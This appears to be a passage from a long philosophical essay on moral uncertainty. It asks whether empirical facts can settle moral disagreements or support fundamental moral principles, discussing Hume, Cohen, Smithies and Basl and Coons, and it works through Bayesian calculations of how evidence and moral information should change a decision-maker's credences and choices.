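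Neither Rawls nor Sunstein treats agreement as proof. Rawls declines to infer that principles are true because an overlapping consensus supports them, and leaves citizens to conclude this if their own views warrant it. Sunstein warns that the commission may have built ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines by copying past sentences. Similarly, the official has a good reason to fund clubs if all three of her views favour them, but all three could still be mistaken.

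### The case that facts would end most moral disagreement

Michael Dickens makes a much bolder claim in *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026), an essay on his blog, Philosophical Multicore. He expects that people could eventually eliminate almost all moral disagreements by discovering facts, because most disagreements that seem to be about ultimate values aren't.

Facts can settle some moral disagreements without anyone changing their moral theory. Forethought notes that two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. One reader, commenting on a copy of *Notes on the possibility of moral progress*, points out that many ancient cultures saw certain diseases as divine punishment. Someone who learns that an infection caused her neighbour's illness no longer has that reason to blame him, whatever moral theory she holds.

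Dickens's own examples are more ambitious:

- **Weighing experiences.** He suspects that there is a fact about how one being's experiences compare with another's, and that people could discover it. He thinks this would settle the dispute between classical utilitarians, who give happiness and suffering equal weight, and negative utilitarians, who give priority to suffering. His guess is that the worst human suffering is far more intense than the greatest happiness, and that negative utilitarians mistake this for a difference in importance.
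- **Personal identity.** On person-affecting views, it is neither good nor bad in itself to create a new person with a happy life. Dickens argues that if nothing deep makes someone the same person over time, then changing an existing life is equivalent to creating a new person, and these views lose the distinction they depend on.
- **Strict duties.** Nobody can be certain what their acts will cause. If a theory forbids any risk of certain harms, it may forbid doing anything at all, and Dickens thinks this would rule it out without any moral premise.
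- **Large numbers.** Most people deny that an enormous population of slightly happy people is better than a small population of very happy ones. Dickens attributes this to scope insensitivity, the tendency to respond to large numbers as though they were much smaller, and thinks people would change their minds if they saw the error.

No trial could establish most of these things. When a reader asks Dickens why he expects anyone to solve the problem of consciousness, he replies that he isn't confident anyone will, but that people have made progress in the past 50 to 100 years. The reader agrees that this is some reason for hope, but objects that each of us has access to only our own consciousness, which seems to make it almost impossible to learn about consciousness by experiment.

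Even if we had the facts, several of the examples would still need a moral premise. A negative utilitarian could accept a perfect measure of intensity and still think that removing a unit of suffering is more urgent than adding a unit of happiness. The argument about personal identity assumes that a distinction has to be metaphysically deep to matter morally, but most people think friendship matters a great deal even though it isn't metaphysically deep.

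Dickens acknowledges this kind of gap in another of his examples, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem derives a version of utilitarianism from conditions on rational preference and the principle that an outcome is better overall if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Dickens thinks research could show whether utility functions describe people's welfare, but he accepts that the principle is moral.

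He also names four of his own beliefs that he can't imagine any investigation supporting or undermining:

1. Pleasure is good and suffering is bad.
2. Nothing except experiences is good or bad in itself.
3. Other people's experiences matter, as well as one's own.
4. All beings' experiences matter equally.

He thinks the fourth belief implies that welfare adds up across individuals, that it is good to create happy people, and that a being's species doesn't affect how much its experiences count. Nearly everyone accepts the first and third beliefs, but many people reject the second and fourth, and he sees no way to resolve those disagreements.

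This is a very large concession, because the second and fourth beliefs cover much of what moral theories dispute. In the official's problem, for example, the autonomy view may be that control over one's life is good even when it makes no difference to how life feels. If so, it contradicts the second belief, and by Dickens's own account no trial can settle whether that view or the hedonist one is true. Another reader rejects the second belief because being happily deceived still seems bad, an objection that recalls Nozick's experience machine.

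Another objection in the comments is that the essay neglects theories that hold some acts are wrong no matter how many people want them. Dickens answers that people who hold such theories also need facts about suffering. For example, some of them would permit factory farming if the chickens suffered little enough and humans benefited enough. He is right that the facts matter to them, but they may still set a different threshold from utilitarians and so reach a different verdict. Facts might well settle most of the moral arguments people have in a typical year without resolving these deeper ones.

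### Where agreement breaks down

People can agree on the facts about population size and still disagree about whether a smaller population is a loss. Forethought estimates that if the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have more than a billion people. On the total view, which says that each additional happy life makes the world better, the shift to smaller families has arguably caused an enormous loss of well-being. On a person-affecting view, the absence of those extra people is no loss in itself.

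Research on animals can narrow the disagreement further, since many people would think differently about eggs if they knew how much a caged hen suffers. But someone who thinks a hen's pain counts for less because she is a hen can accept every finding about how intense that pain is and still hold that view.

A new fact could end an agreement between utilitarians and defenders of rights. Both can support basic liberties as long as those liberties make people better off. Rawls doubts that utilitarians belong in a stable consensus, because restricting some people's liberties might maximise total welfare, but he hopes they can support the liberties indirectly, as a means to the greatest welfare. If a study showed that silencing a small, unpopular sect would make everyone else much happier and do its members little harm, utilitarians would have less reason to defend the sect's freedom of speech,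 while people who believe in a right to speak would have as much reason as before.

Agreement about health and wealth may also end as people get more of them. Forethought is mainly concerned with a future in which advanced AI has made people vastly richer and much better at getting exactly what they aim for. Today a hedonist and a desire theorist would both start by curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty. Much further down their lists of priorities, the hedonist might want to turn people's lives into undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any desires left to satisfy, and the desire theorist might think that a terrible waste.

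Forethought compares this to two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions. They will still be close together after ten metres, but not after a hundred miles. This is a good reason to doubt that today's agreement would last into such a future, but it doesn't give a city with cholera any reason to delay building a well.

### Costs elsewhere

Sometimes a choice seems to suit every theory only because people have considered it in isolation. Several philosophers have argued that anyone unsure whether animals matter should avoid meat, because eating animals is a grave wrong if they matter, and a vegetarian gives up only a little enjoyment if they don't. Dan Moller adds that no moral view seems to forbid avoiding meat, so only eating it carries moral risk.

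MacAskill and colleagues reply that some moral views may forbid abstaining from meat. Buying meat leads farmers to raise more animals, and some of these, including cows and sheep, appear to have moderately happy lives. On the total view, it may therefore be wrong not to buy beef. Someone who thinks it wrong to be complicit in killing animals will disagree, however pleasant the animals' lives were. So evidence that cattle live well would widen the disagreement between these two views.

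We could restrict the argument to factory-farmed chickens, whose lives seem so bad that almost everyone would think it wrong to bring more of them into existence. MacAskill and colleagues think that avoiding this meat is basically the right conclusion, but that it still depends on what else someone could do with her time and money. If a strict vegetarian diet cost just $1.53 a week more than eating whatever was cheapest, the difference over forty years would be roughly the $3,200 it costs to save a life. Someone with a strong duty to donate might do better to eat the cheapest food, including meat, and donate the savings. They acknowledge that a vegetarian diet may well be cheaper than a typical one, but it can't be cheaper than always eating whatever is cheapest.

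They call these interaction effects, which can also disrupt the weaker agreement about knowledge and beauty. Hedonists don't object to a library in itself, but they would object if the city closed a pain clinic to pay for it. MacAskill and colleagues argue that people have to work out how much credence each moral view deserves before drawing practical conclusions. Someone deciding whether to buy beef can look up how cattle live and what beans cost, but she also needs to decide how likely it is that the total view is correct and that there is a duty to donate.

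## Whether facts can support a fundamental moral principle

Someone who already accepts a moral theory can use facts to work out what it recommends. It is harder to see how facts could give anyone a reason to accept the theory. Someone might argue that isolation harms people, so it is wrong to isolate them. Researchers can find out whether isolated people sleep badly, fall ill more often or die younger. But a person could accept all of these findings and still ask why it is wrong to cause these effects, and more studies of this kind wouldn't answer that question.

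### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume raised the difficulty in 1739, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He noticed that writers on morality would describe how things are and then, without warning, start describing how they ought to be. He wanted them to explain how this new relation, "ought", could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it". Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* sums up the passage as "No-Ought-From-Is", meaning that nobody can deduce a conclusion containing moral words from premises that contain none. Smithies, in *Moral Knowledge by Deduction*, notes that scholars disagree about whether Hume meant this as a law or only as a challenge.

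The slogan that you can't derive an "ought" from an "is" is false if taken literally. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior pointed out that "Tea-drinking is common in England" implies "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be ...". This argument reaches a conclusion containing "ought" from a premise with no moral words, and it is valid because "A" always implies "A or B".

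Nobody can learn how to treat New Zealanders from this argument. The only reason to believe that either the English drink a lot of tea or New Zealanders ought to be shot is that the English drink a lot of tea. To conclude that New Zealanders ought to be shot, you would have to discover that the English don't drink much tea, and then you would no longer have any reason to believe the either-or statement. The argument's validity doesn't depend on the moral phrase either, since it would be just as valid with "is a hedgehog" in place of "ought to be shot".

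A more promising way to get from facts to a moral principle is to define moral terms in non-moral ones. If "wrong" meant "harmful", anyone who showed that isolation is harmful would have shown that it is wrong. G. E. Moore objected to all such definitions in 1903. Nobody who understands the word "bachelor" can seriously wonder whether bachelors are unmarried, but someone can know that a punch will harm a mugger and still sensibly wonder whether it would be wrong to throw it. Moore thought the question stays open whatever non-moral description replaces "harmful". Smithies adds, following Paul Boghossian, that we can't settle it by agreeing on a definition. Even if we all agreed to use "wrong" to mean "harmful", people could still ask whether they should do things that are wrong in that sense.

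Moore's argument is about what words mean, which limits what it can prove. Ancient scientists understood the word "water" and could sensibly have wondered whether water contained oxygen. It does, and nothing without oxygen could be water. Ethical naturalists think that wrongness might similarly turn out to be some natural property, even though the word "wrong" doesn't mean that. They then need a way to find out which property it is, as chemists did for water.

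### Cohen's argument

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen reached a stronger conclusion than Hume's by a different route. He was arguing with Rawls, who thought that principles of justice depend partly on "the conditions of our life as we know it". Cohen held that no fundamental principle depends on facts at all. By a principle he meant a general directive that tells people what they ought or ought not to do. By a fact he meant any other truth that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets out his three premises, which come to this:

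1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. The explanation involves a more ultimate principle, which someone could go on holding even if she stopped believing the fact.
3. These explanations do not go on for ever, so they end in a principle that no fact supports.

According to Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, Cohen thought the idea behind the first premise was self-evident. He offered no proof of the second, but challenged anyone who doubted it to find a fact that supports a principle without the help of another principle. He defended the third by arguing that few people believe there are infinitely many principles, and that someone who could never finish explaining why she holds a principle would not really know why she holds it.

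Cohen's example begins with the principle that we should keep our promises. Someone might hold it because people can pursue their projects safely only when others keep their promises. That fact supports the principle only if we ought to help people pursue their projects. She might believe we ought to help them because people can't be happy unless they can pursue their projects, which is a reason only if we ought to promote happiness. If she has no further fact to support promoting happiness, her justification ends with that principle.

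The argument about isolation works the same way. "Isolation harms people" supports "it is wrong to isolate people" only when combined with a principle such as "it is wrong to harm people without a good reason". If researchers found that isolation does no harm, a sensible person would drop her objection to isolation but not her objection to harm. She might explain that harm matters because harmed people are less able to flourish, but then she needs a principle about flourishing. Research on isolation, however good, gives no support to that principle.

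Johannsen, in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*, uses Cohen's discussion of slavery to argue that, if Cohen is right, people who defend a fundamental principle can't dismiss a counterexample as unrealistic. Some people object to utilitarianism because a society that adopted it might one day have to introduce slavery to maximise happiness. Utilitarians could answer them with conclusive evidence that slavery will never maximise happiness. Others object that even if slavery did maximise happiness, that would not be a good reason to introduce it. Such evidence can't answer them, because they are objecting to the principle and not to its likely results.

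Some critics have compared Cohen to the tortoise in a story by Lewis Carroll. The tortoise grants the premises of a valid argument but won't accept the conclusion until someone adds another premise stating that it follows, then demands a further premise about that one, and so on forever. Ypi (2012) also argues that Cohen's thesis leads to an infinite regress. Cohen's answer, which Bertram quotes, is that he is asking why a particular fact supports a particular principle, not what makes an inference valid, and nobody can ask his question about a principle that no fact supports.

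### Replies to Cohen

Pogge (2008), in *Cohen to the Rescue!*, shows that Cohen's conclusion need not make morality indifferent to what people are like. He distinguishes facts that a principle mentions from facts that must hold for the principle to apply. "Do not isolate people" might apply only as long as people need company, in which case it depends on a fact. "Do not isolate creatures that suffer when they are alone" instead mentions the relevant fact. It forbids isolating a child, allows you to leave an octopus by itself, and would need no revision if biologists discovered that octopuses get lonely. Pogge thinks that Cohen would probably have accepted fundamental principles that mention facts.

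Kofman (2012), in *How Insensitive*, thinks Cohen's thesis is trivial. Anyone who holds a principle because of a fact can rewrite it as "if the fact holds, follow the principle", which no longer depends on the fact but doesn't explain anything either. For example, if George ought to visit his mother in hospital, we don't explain why by adding that anyone identical to George and in his situation ought to visit his mother. Kofman accepts that a more general principle, such as "waste is wrong", does explain why we should switch off lights in empty rooms. But he thinks that once we have described the relevant facts as generally as possible, we can only restate them with an "if" or resort to platitudes. Rawls could do the same with his own principles, by saying that *if* human life is as we know it, goods should be distributed in such and such a way. The dispute about whether his principles depend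 on facts would then be largely verbal.

This is a fair complaint about how much Cohen achieved. Bertram disagrees, because he expects the principles at the end of the chain to be quite substantive, such as one giving all beings with certain characteristics a right to equal concern and respect. Even if Kofman is right, the complaint doesn't help anyone who hopes to support a fundamental principle with facts. Research can show that isolation harms people, but that finding doesn't support the principle that if isolation harms people, it is wrong to isolate them.

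Constructivists reply, more radically, that moral principles are valid because a suitable procedure would select them, not because they match independent moral facts. In Rawls's version, imaginary people choose the principles for their society without knowing what place they will occupy in it, but they do know general facts about psychology and economics. If these people knew what isolation does to human beings, they would presumably reject rules that let anyone impose it freely. The facts about isolation would then be part of what makes their chosen principles valid.

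Cohen would ask why we should follow the procedure. Ronzoni and Valentini, in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, suggest this answer:

- We should follow it because it is the best way to justify principles without assuming that there are independent moral facts.
- We should avoid that assumption because nobody has compelling proof for it or against it.
- We should avoid unproved assumptions of this sort because no theory should start from claims that go beyond what we can plausibly say we know.

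The chain ends in a principle that no fact supports, as Cohen said it must. But this principle is advice about how to build theories, not how to treat other people, so the most fundamental principles about how to act could still depend on facts.

Cohen had anticipated a reply of this kind, and objected that Rawls's procedure already assumes that people are free and equal, which is a moral principle. Ronzoni and Valentini think reason alone might require this assumption. They imagine three people who have to live together. One wants a hierarchy, another wants ginger-haired people to get a larger share, and the third wants equality. None of them can prove the others wrong. If one proposes that everybody should obey a dictator, the others can ask why they should accept that, and nobody can give them an answer they have reason to believe. According to Ronzoni and Valentini, it would be irrational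 to impose a view on people who might be right.

This last step is doubtful. A strong man could admit that his neighbours might be right and impose his view anyway, because he prefers getting his way to being able to justify himself. He is behaving badly, but he isn't obviously making a mistake in reasoning. Ronzoni and Valentini say that they have only sketched what a constructivist explanation would look like. They claim to have shown that Cohen's argument doesn't rule one out, which seems correct.

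### What makes a principle true and what shows that it is true

Kofman also finds it "entirely mysterious" how anyone could defend a principle such as utilitarianism without looking hard at facts about human beings. He may be right even if Cohen is right that no such fact makes the principle true. In a comment on Mandle's post, the philosopher Tom Hurka points out that what explains a truth can be entirely different from how we learn it. Gravity explains why a ball falls to the ground, but people discovered the law of gravity by watching things like balls fall. Hurka takes Cohen's argument to be only about explanation.

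Mandle doubts that the distinction carries over to morality. We can ask what justifies a moral principle, but it makes no sense to ask what justifies a ball's fall, only what explains it. Mandle doesn't see how explaining why a principle is true involves more than giving good reasons to believe it. Bertram replies that he might believe a principle simply because a reliable expert told him so. Mandle accepts that the expert's word doesn't justify the principle itself, and says that an expert is reliable only if she is responding to the real reasons for it. But this concedes the main point, since her word gives Bertram a reason to believe a principle that would have been just as true if she had said nothing.

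A calculator does the same for arithmetic. Suppose you use one to multiply 4,357 by 869, and it shows 3,786,233. It would have shown nothing if its battery had been flat, but the product couldn't have been different.

We can ask Cohen's question about the calculator. Its display supports the claim that the product is 3,786,233 because the calculator is well made and in working order, which is not a more ultimate truth of arithmetic. Similarly, the expert's word supports the moral principle because she is usually right about such things, which is not a directive telling anyone what to do. So Cohen's second premise may hold for the facts that make a principle correct, but it fails for facts that are merely evidence. There could be evidence for a fundamental principle even if his thesis is true.

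Cohen might not have welcomed this conclusion. In a footnote that Mandle quotes, he accepts that people may develop a moral theory by adjusting particular judgements and general principles to fit each other. But he rejects a version of this method that "adds factual beliefs to the mix". His three premises don't support this further restriction.

Anyone who wants to use facts as evidence for a fundamental moral principle has to identify a source we have reason to trust on moral questions, as we trust a calculator on arithmetic. We trust a calculator because its designers made its display depend on the arithmetic, and because we can check it on sums we can do ourselves. To trust a moral expert, we would need to be able to recognise that the expert had a record of being right. We might trust a psychological process because of how well it does on other questions, as Sinhababu proposes.

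How people's lives go is less obviously evidence for a moral principle, because nobody designed human life to go better when people follow true principles. The claim that the whole point of morality is to make lives go well could serve as a bridge premise from such evidence to a principle, but a believer in strict duties has little reason to accept it. Even those who accept it need to know how strongly a given finding counts, which depends on how much more probable the finding would be if the principle were true than if it were false.

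### Deducing moral conclusions from facts

Smithies thinks that people don't need any such instrument, because they can deduce moral conclusions from non-moral facts alone. The argument assumes that there are some moral facts and that each is guaranteed by some non-moral fact, so that anyone who did exactly what a wrongdoer did, in exactly the same circumstances, would be acting just as wrongly. It also assumes that people can know some of these non-moral facts.

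In an example Smithies takes from Gilbert Harman, you see teenagers torturing a cat for fun and conclude that they are doing something wrong. Most philosophers would say you also relied on a moral premise, such as "it is always wrong to torture cats for fun". Smithies thinks this gets things backwards. Someone who witnesses a murder can know that it is wrong without being able to state a principle that distinguishes it from killing in self-defence. And if every moral conclusion needed a moral premise, we would have to explain how anyone came to know the first moral premise.

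Knowing one fact doesn't always let you deduce another that it guarantees. Water always contains oxygen, but an ancient scientist who knew his cup held water couldn't have deduced that it held oxygen. So Smithies requires what the paper calls evidential entailment, which means that no possible evidence could make the premise more probable than the conclusion. "This is red" entails "this is coloured" in that sense. On Smithies's view, if your evidence makes it 90% likely that the teenagers are torturing a cat for fun, it must make it at least 90% likely that they are doing something wrong.

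An obvious objection is that most moral rules have exceptions. "He broke his promise" doesn't entail "he did something wrong", because he might have broken it to rescue a drowning toddler, and nobody could list every possible excuse. Smithies replies that people know far more than they could list. Anyone looking round an office knows that it contains no elephants or waterfalls, without having to list everything that isn't there. In the same way, you can know that a friend had no excuse for breaking his promise without listing every possible excuse.

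A nihilist, who denies that anything is wrong, including torturing cats, is harder to answer. Smithies agrees that the nihilist understands moral language, and offers no general test for which entailments are evidential. The case for the view is that it explains moral knowledge better than its rivals do. That may persuade people who already think they know that the teenagers are acting wrongly, but it gives a doubter no independent reason to move from "is" to "ought".

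Even if Smithies is right, observation supports only the verdict about these particular teenagers. You can reach the general principle without observing anything. You suppose that someone is torturing a cat for fun, deduce that they are acting wrongly, and conclude that anyone who does this acts wrongly. So this argument against Hume's law doesn't undermine Cohen's claim that fundamental principles are independent of observed facts.

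It also implies that a perfectly rational person would be certain of every necessary moral truth, just as she would be certain of every truth of logic. By that standard, the official who divides her credence among three moral views is less than perfectly rational. Smithies doesn't think this makes people like her irrational in the ordinary sense. People who know all the relevant facts may still be unable to deduce the answer to a hard moral question, such as whether it was permissible to execute Saddam Hussein. Smithies suggests that they reflect further or defer to someone with more moral expertise, which a perfectly rational person wouldn't need to do.

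### Deducing facts from moral premises

People are also reluctant to infer an "is" from an "ought". In *Ought to Is* (Basl and Coons 2017), a student called Smart Alec has always been sure that it is wrong to kill an innocent child, and he has become convinced that maximising utility is never wrong. He claims to have discovered that killing an innocent child never maximises utility.

Alec's argument is valid, and he has some reason to believe each premise, yet nobody would accept his conclusion. Alex Barber suggested that people reject such inferences because none of us believes in objective moral truths, though we don't realise it. Basl and Coons reply that if that were so, we would object to moral premises in general. But we argue about their merits all the time, and object only when someone uses them to learn about the world.

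Their own explanation is that Alec mistakenly takes both principles to be true whatever the facts turn out to be. Together, the principles would then imply that killing an innocent child *couldn't* maximise utility in any possible circumstances. That is almost certainly false, and a possible counterexample is enough to refute it, even if no real one exists. Nobody can rationally be more confident in a set of premises than in something they entail, just as you can't be more confident that a card is a diamond than that it is red. If Alec's credence in the impossibility claim is 0.01, his credence that both principles are true can't exceed 0.01. He might insist that his reasoning has raised the figure to 0.02, but he should still think that at least one of his principles is false.

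Other moral beliefs do depend on how things happen to be. Basl and Coons describe a "moral scientist" who has overslept and hears his hungry children. He judges that he should get out of bed, but he also believes that he shouldn't if there is a weight-sensitive bomb under the bed. He concludes that there is no bomb and goes back to sleep.

His judgement that he should get up is no evidence about whether there is a bomb. Either he was already assuming that there wasn't one, in which case the moral reasoning adds nothing, or he was entitled to conclude only that he should get up *if* there wasn't one. Basl and Coons call the general principle the mediated access assumption. When a moral claim depends on some fact, your grounds for the claim give you no reason to believe the fact unless they would support it independently. They accept that you could learn from a reliable adviser that you ought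 to do something, and infer that you can, but only because the adviser, or someone the adviser relied on, had independent access to the facts about what you can do.

They don't claim to have proved this assumption, but it is hard to make sense of the bed case without it. Inferring values from facts can be circular in a similar way. Suppose the elders of a strict community argue that their code is correct because people who keep it flourish. If they count obedience to the code as a large part of flourishing, their finding follows largely from their definition, not from observing people. They would do better to count something that an outsider could check without first deciding whether the code is correct, such as how long people live or whether they have friends.

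## How strong the evidence must be to change credences and choices

Suppose the elders do this, and an outsider confirms that people who keep the code live longer than their neighbours. Whether anyone should be more confident in the code depends on whether this finding is more probable if the code is correct than if it is mistaken. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, expresses this comparison as a number.

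### Bayes' rule

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the credence that it is true divided by the credence that it is false, so a credence of 0.25 is the same as odds of 1 to 3.

New odds = old odds × P(E | T) / P(E | not T)

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the finding E supports the claim T. It is the probability of E if T is true, P(E | T), divided by the probability of E if T is false, P(E | not T).

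Yeo's *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics* gives a medical example. A doctor has a credence of 0.2 that her patient has a disease. A test comes back positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 30% of people who don't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. That result raises the odds that the patient has the disease from 1:4 to 3:4, a credence of 0.43, so the patient is still more likely not to have it.

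If a finding is equally probable whether or not a claim is true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence in the claim doesn't change. Most findings about welfare are like this for most fundamental moral principles. Research on isolation, for example, gives no support to the principle that harming people is wrong, because we would expect isolated people to sleep badly whether or not the principle is true.

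People who agree about a likelihood ratio can also still have very different credences. A ratio of 2 raises a credence of 0.25 to 0.40, but a credence of 0.01 only to about 0.02. The starting credence must not already reflect the finding. Someone who was drawn to a moral view because she knew that lonely people die young shouldn't count that fact again when she reads it in a journal.

Yeo notes that these probabilities describe only how confident we should be, like the probabilities we assign to an unknown digit of π. They therefore make sense even if a true fundamental principle couldn't have been false.

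The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that nobody can test moral principles against the world as scientists test theirs. McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, rejects the assumption that an observation supports only what would explain it. A falling barometer is good evidence that there will be a storm tomorrow, even though tomorrow's storm doesn't explain today's reading. Similarly, a moral principle needn't explain why people live long for their long lives to be evidence for it. But something has to make the finding more probable if the principle is true, and for findings about flourishing, a bridge premise has to do this.

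### Adding a bridge premise

The official choosing between cash payments and community clubs reads that villages whose members put personal ties ahead of income and independence are unusually healthy. The villages are so unlike her city that she learns nothing new about what either programme would do, so she keeps her original scores. But she is somewhat inclined to accept the bridge premise that people who live by a correct moral view tend to do well. If she accepts it, the finding is evidence for the relationship-centred view.

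She isn't certain of the bridge premise, so she has to average over the possibilities that it is true and that it is false. The effective likelihood ratio is:

LR = [b·p1 + (1 − b)·q] / [b·p0 + (1 − b)·q]

- b is her credence in the bridge premise.
- p1 is the probability of the finding if the bridge premise and the relationship-centred view are both true.
- p0 is the probability of the finding if the bridge premise is true and the relationship-centred view is false.
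- q is the probability of the finding if the bridge premise is false.

The top line is the probability of the finding if the relationship-centred view is true, and the bottom line is its probability if that view is false. The same q appears in both because, without the bridge, how the villagers fare doesn't depend on which moral view is correct. The same b appears in both because we assume the bridge premise and the relationship-centred view are independent, meaning that before she reads about the villages, she thinks the premise is equally likely to be true whether or not the view is.

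Suppose she sets p1 at 0.8, p0 at 0.4 and q at 0.6. If she is sure of the bridge premise, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4, or 2. If she is sure it is false, the ratio is 0.6/0.6, or 1, so she learns nothing about morality.

If her other two views keep their relative shares as her credence in the relationship-centred view rises, cash keeps an average lead of 3.4 points across those two views. Clubs lead by 7 on the relationship-centred view, so the programmes are level when her credence in it is 3.4/10.4, or about 0.33. She started at 0.25, so to change her decision, the evidence must favour that view by a likelihood ratio of at least 1.46.

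| Credence in bridge (b) | Likelihood ratio | New credence in relationship-centred view | Cash | Clubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.22 | 0.29 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.56 | 1.46 | 0.33 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

If she is certain of the bridge premise, she should switch to clubs. If her credence in it is 0.3, she should become slightly more sympathetic to the relationship-centred view but still fund cash. The break-even point is about 0.56, so she has to think the bridge premise more likely true than false for the evidence from the villages to change her choice. These figures are invented, but anyone who wants to change a decision using such evidence needs similar ones, and it is hard to see how she could measure p1 or p0.

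The independence assumption is also doubtful. Someone who thinks that morality is about the ties that sustain people might expect moral people to do well, while a defender of autonomy might expect free people to make themselves miserable fairly often. If the official's credence in the bridge premise is 0.9 given that the relationship-centred view is true and 0.3 given that it is false, she should use 0.9 in the top line and 0.3 in the bottom one, which gives a ratio of 1.44. Using her overall credence of 0.45 in both lines would have given 1.35.

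### Better studies and better bridges

Scientists face a similar problem when they don't fully trust their equipment. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, compare several ways to confirm a hypothesis with such equipment, including repeating a measurement, measuring something else the hypothesis predicts, and calibrating the instrument. In the official's case, the bridge premise corresponds to the instrument's reliability.

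Repeating the study of the villages would help only if she doubted its result. So far she has treated the result as certain. If she is sure of the bridge premise but only 90% sure that the villagers are healthier, she should average the credence she would have if they are, 0.40, with the credence she would have if they aren't, 0.10. This gives 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.37, which is still enough for clubs to win. Clubs win as long as she is at least 76% sure of the result.

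But if her credence in the bridge premise is 0.3, even certainty about the villagers' health gets her only to 0.29. A good argument that raised her credence in the bridge premise to 0.6 before she took account of the villages would do more than any number of replications. The same finding would then take her to 0.33, just past the break-even point.

The finding should also change her credence in the bridge premise. On her figures, healthy villagers were slightly more probable if the premise was false (0.6) than if it was true (0.5, averaging over the moral views). If she began with a credence of 0.3 in the premise, she should lower it to about 0.26 and start from that figure when she assesses the next finding.

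Someone might say only that her credence in the bridge premise is between 0.3 and 0.7. Her credence in the relationship-centred view then ends up between 0.29 and 0.35. The break-even point lies inside that range, so she still doesn't know which programme to fund. A range can also be so wide that evidence doesn't change it, which Vallinder describes as a known problem for theories that replace a single credence with a set of credences. If her credences in a claim include every number between 0 and 1, a likelihood ratio of 2 raises each one, but together they still fill the whole range.

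### What moral information is worth

If the official hadn't yet read about the villages, she might wonder whether to pay for the study. MacAskill and colleagues use the term "moral information" for anything that should change someone's credence in a fundamental moral claim, whether it is a finding, an argument or an experience. They value it as decision theorists value a weather forecast, by how much better they expect the choice to be with it than without it. Information that couldn't change the choice therefore has no value, apart from any peace of mind it brings.

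In their main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. If she gives it to the Against Malaria Foundation, every $100 provides one extra year of healthy human life, or 100,000 years in all. If she funds campaigns against battery cages, every $100 gives 3,800 hens about a year each outside a cage. She has a credence of 0.99 that this is worth nothing, and 0.01 that getting one hen out of a cage is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If the latter is true, the campaigns would do as much good as 3.8 million healthy years. Multiplying by 0.01 gives 38,000 years, which is less than the 100,000 from the malaria work, so she should fund the malaria work.

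Suppose someone could tell her for certain whether the hens matter. She thinks there is a 99% chance she would hear that they don't, which wouldn't change her choice, and a 1% chance she would hear that they do, in which case she would switch and do an extra 3.7 million healthy years' worth of good. The information is therefore worth 1% of that, or 37,000 healthy years, which would cost $3.7 million to provide through the malaria charity. She should be willing to pay up to that much on top of her $10 million, or up to $2.7 million if it had to come out of the $10 million.

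She can't be certain, but she could find out which side has the stronger philosophical arguments. If she thinks the side with the stronger arguments is right 90% of the time, she should expect a 10.8% chance that the arguments favour the hens, made up of a 0.9% chance that they do so correctly and a 9.9% chance that they do so wrongly.

| Reliability | Chance it favours the hens | Her credence if it does | Value of finding out |
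|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1 | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 10.8% | 0.083 | $2.3 million |
| 75% | 25.5% | 0.029 | $0.3 million |
| 70% | 30.4% | 0.023 | nothing |

The value falls to zero because, as with the clubs, evidence must pass a threshold to change the choice. She should switch from the malaria work to the hens once her credence that hens matter exceeds 0.026, and raising it that far from 0.01 takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. A source that is right 75% of the time has a ratio of 0.75/0.25, or 3, which is enough. At 70% the ratio is only 2.3, so she would fund the malaria work whatever she heard.

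MacAskill and colleagues apply the same method to time. They imagine a student who could save a hundred lives as an aid worker or make 22 of her relatives much better off by becoming a lawyer. She is 95% confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and 5% confident that they matter equally. On their figures, she should be willing to spend just over sixteen years of a forty-year career studying ethics if that would settle the question. They don't suggest that she do so, since she might learn most of what she needs in a few years.

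The reliability figure is the weak point in these calculations. Lowering it from 90% to 70% reduces the value of the foundation's research from $2.3 million to zero, and nobody can check how often philosophers are right. MacAskill and colleagues suggest estimating the value of further study from how often past study has changed one's mind, and how much difference that made. Christian Tarsney objects that such changes may only show overconfidence. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people do sometimes overreact to new arguments, but that self-interest and conformity also stop people from changing their minds when they should. Both tendencies probably exist, but neither can be used to set the reliability figure. Even if someone changes her mind about hens every year, that shows only that study affects her views, not that it makes them more accurate.

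A study of the villages would be worth something to the official only if she had enough confidence in the bridge premise. If she were sure of the premise, she would expect a 50% chance that the result would make her switch to clubs. Switching would improve her choice by 0.76 points, so the study would be worth 0.38 points. If her credence in the premise were 0.3, she would fund cash whatever the result, so the study would be worth nothing for this decision.

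### Whether moral confidence obeys the laws of probability

All these calculations assume that confidence in moral claims works like probability, so that, for example, confidence in a claim and confidence in its denial add up to 1. *Reasoning with comparative moral judgements* (Nissan-Rozen, 2017) calls this assumption moral Bayesianism and argues that people can't reason properly about morality without something like it.

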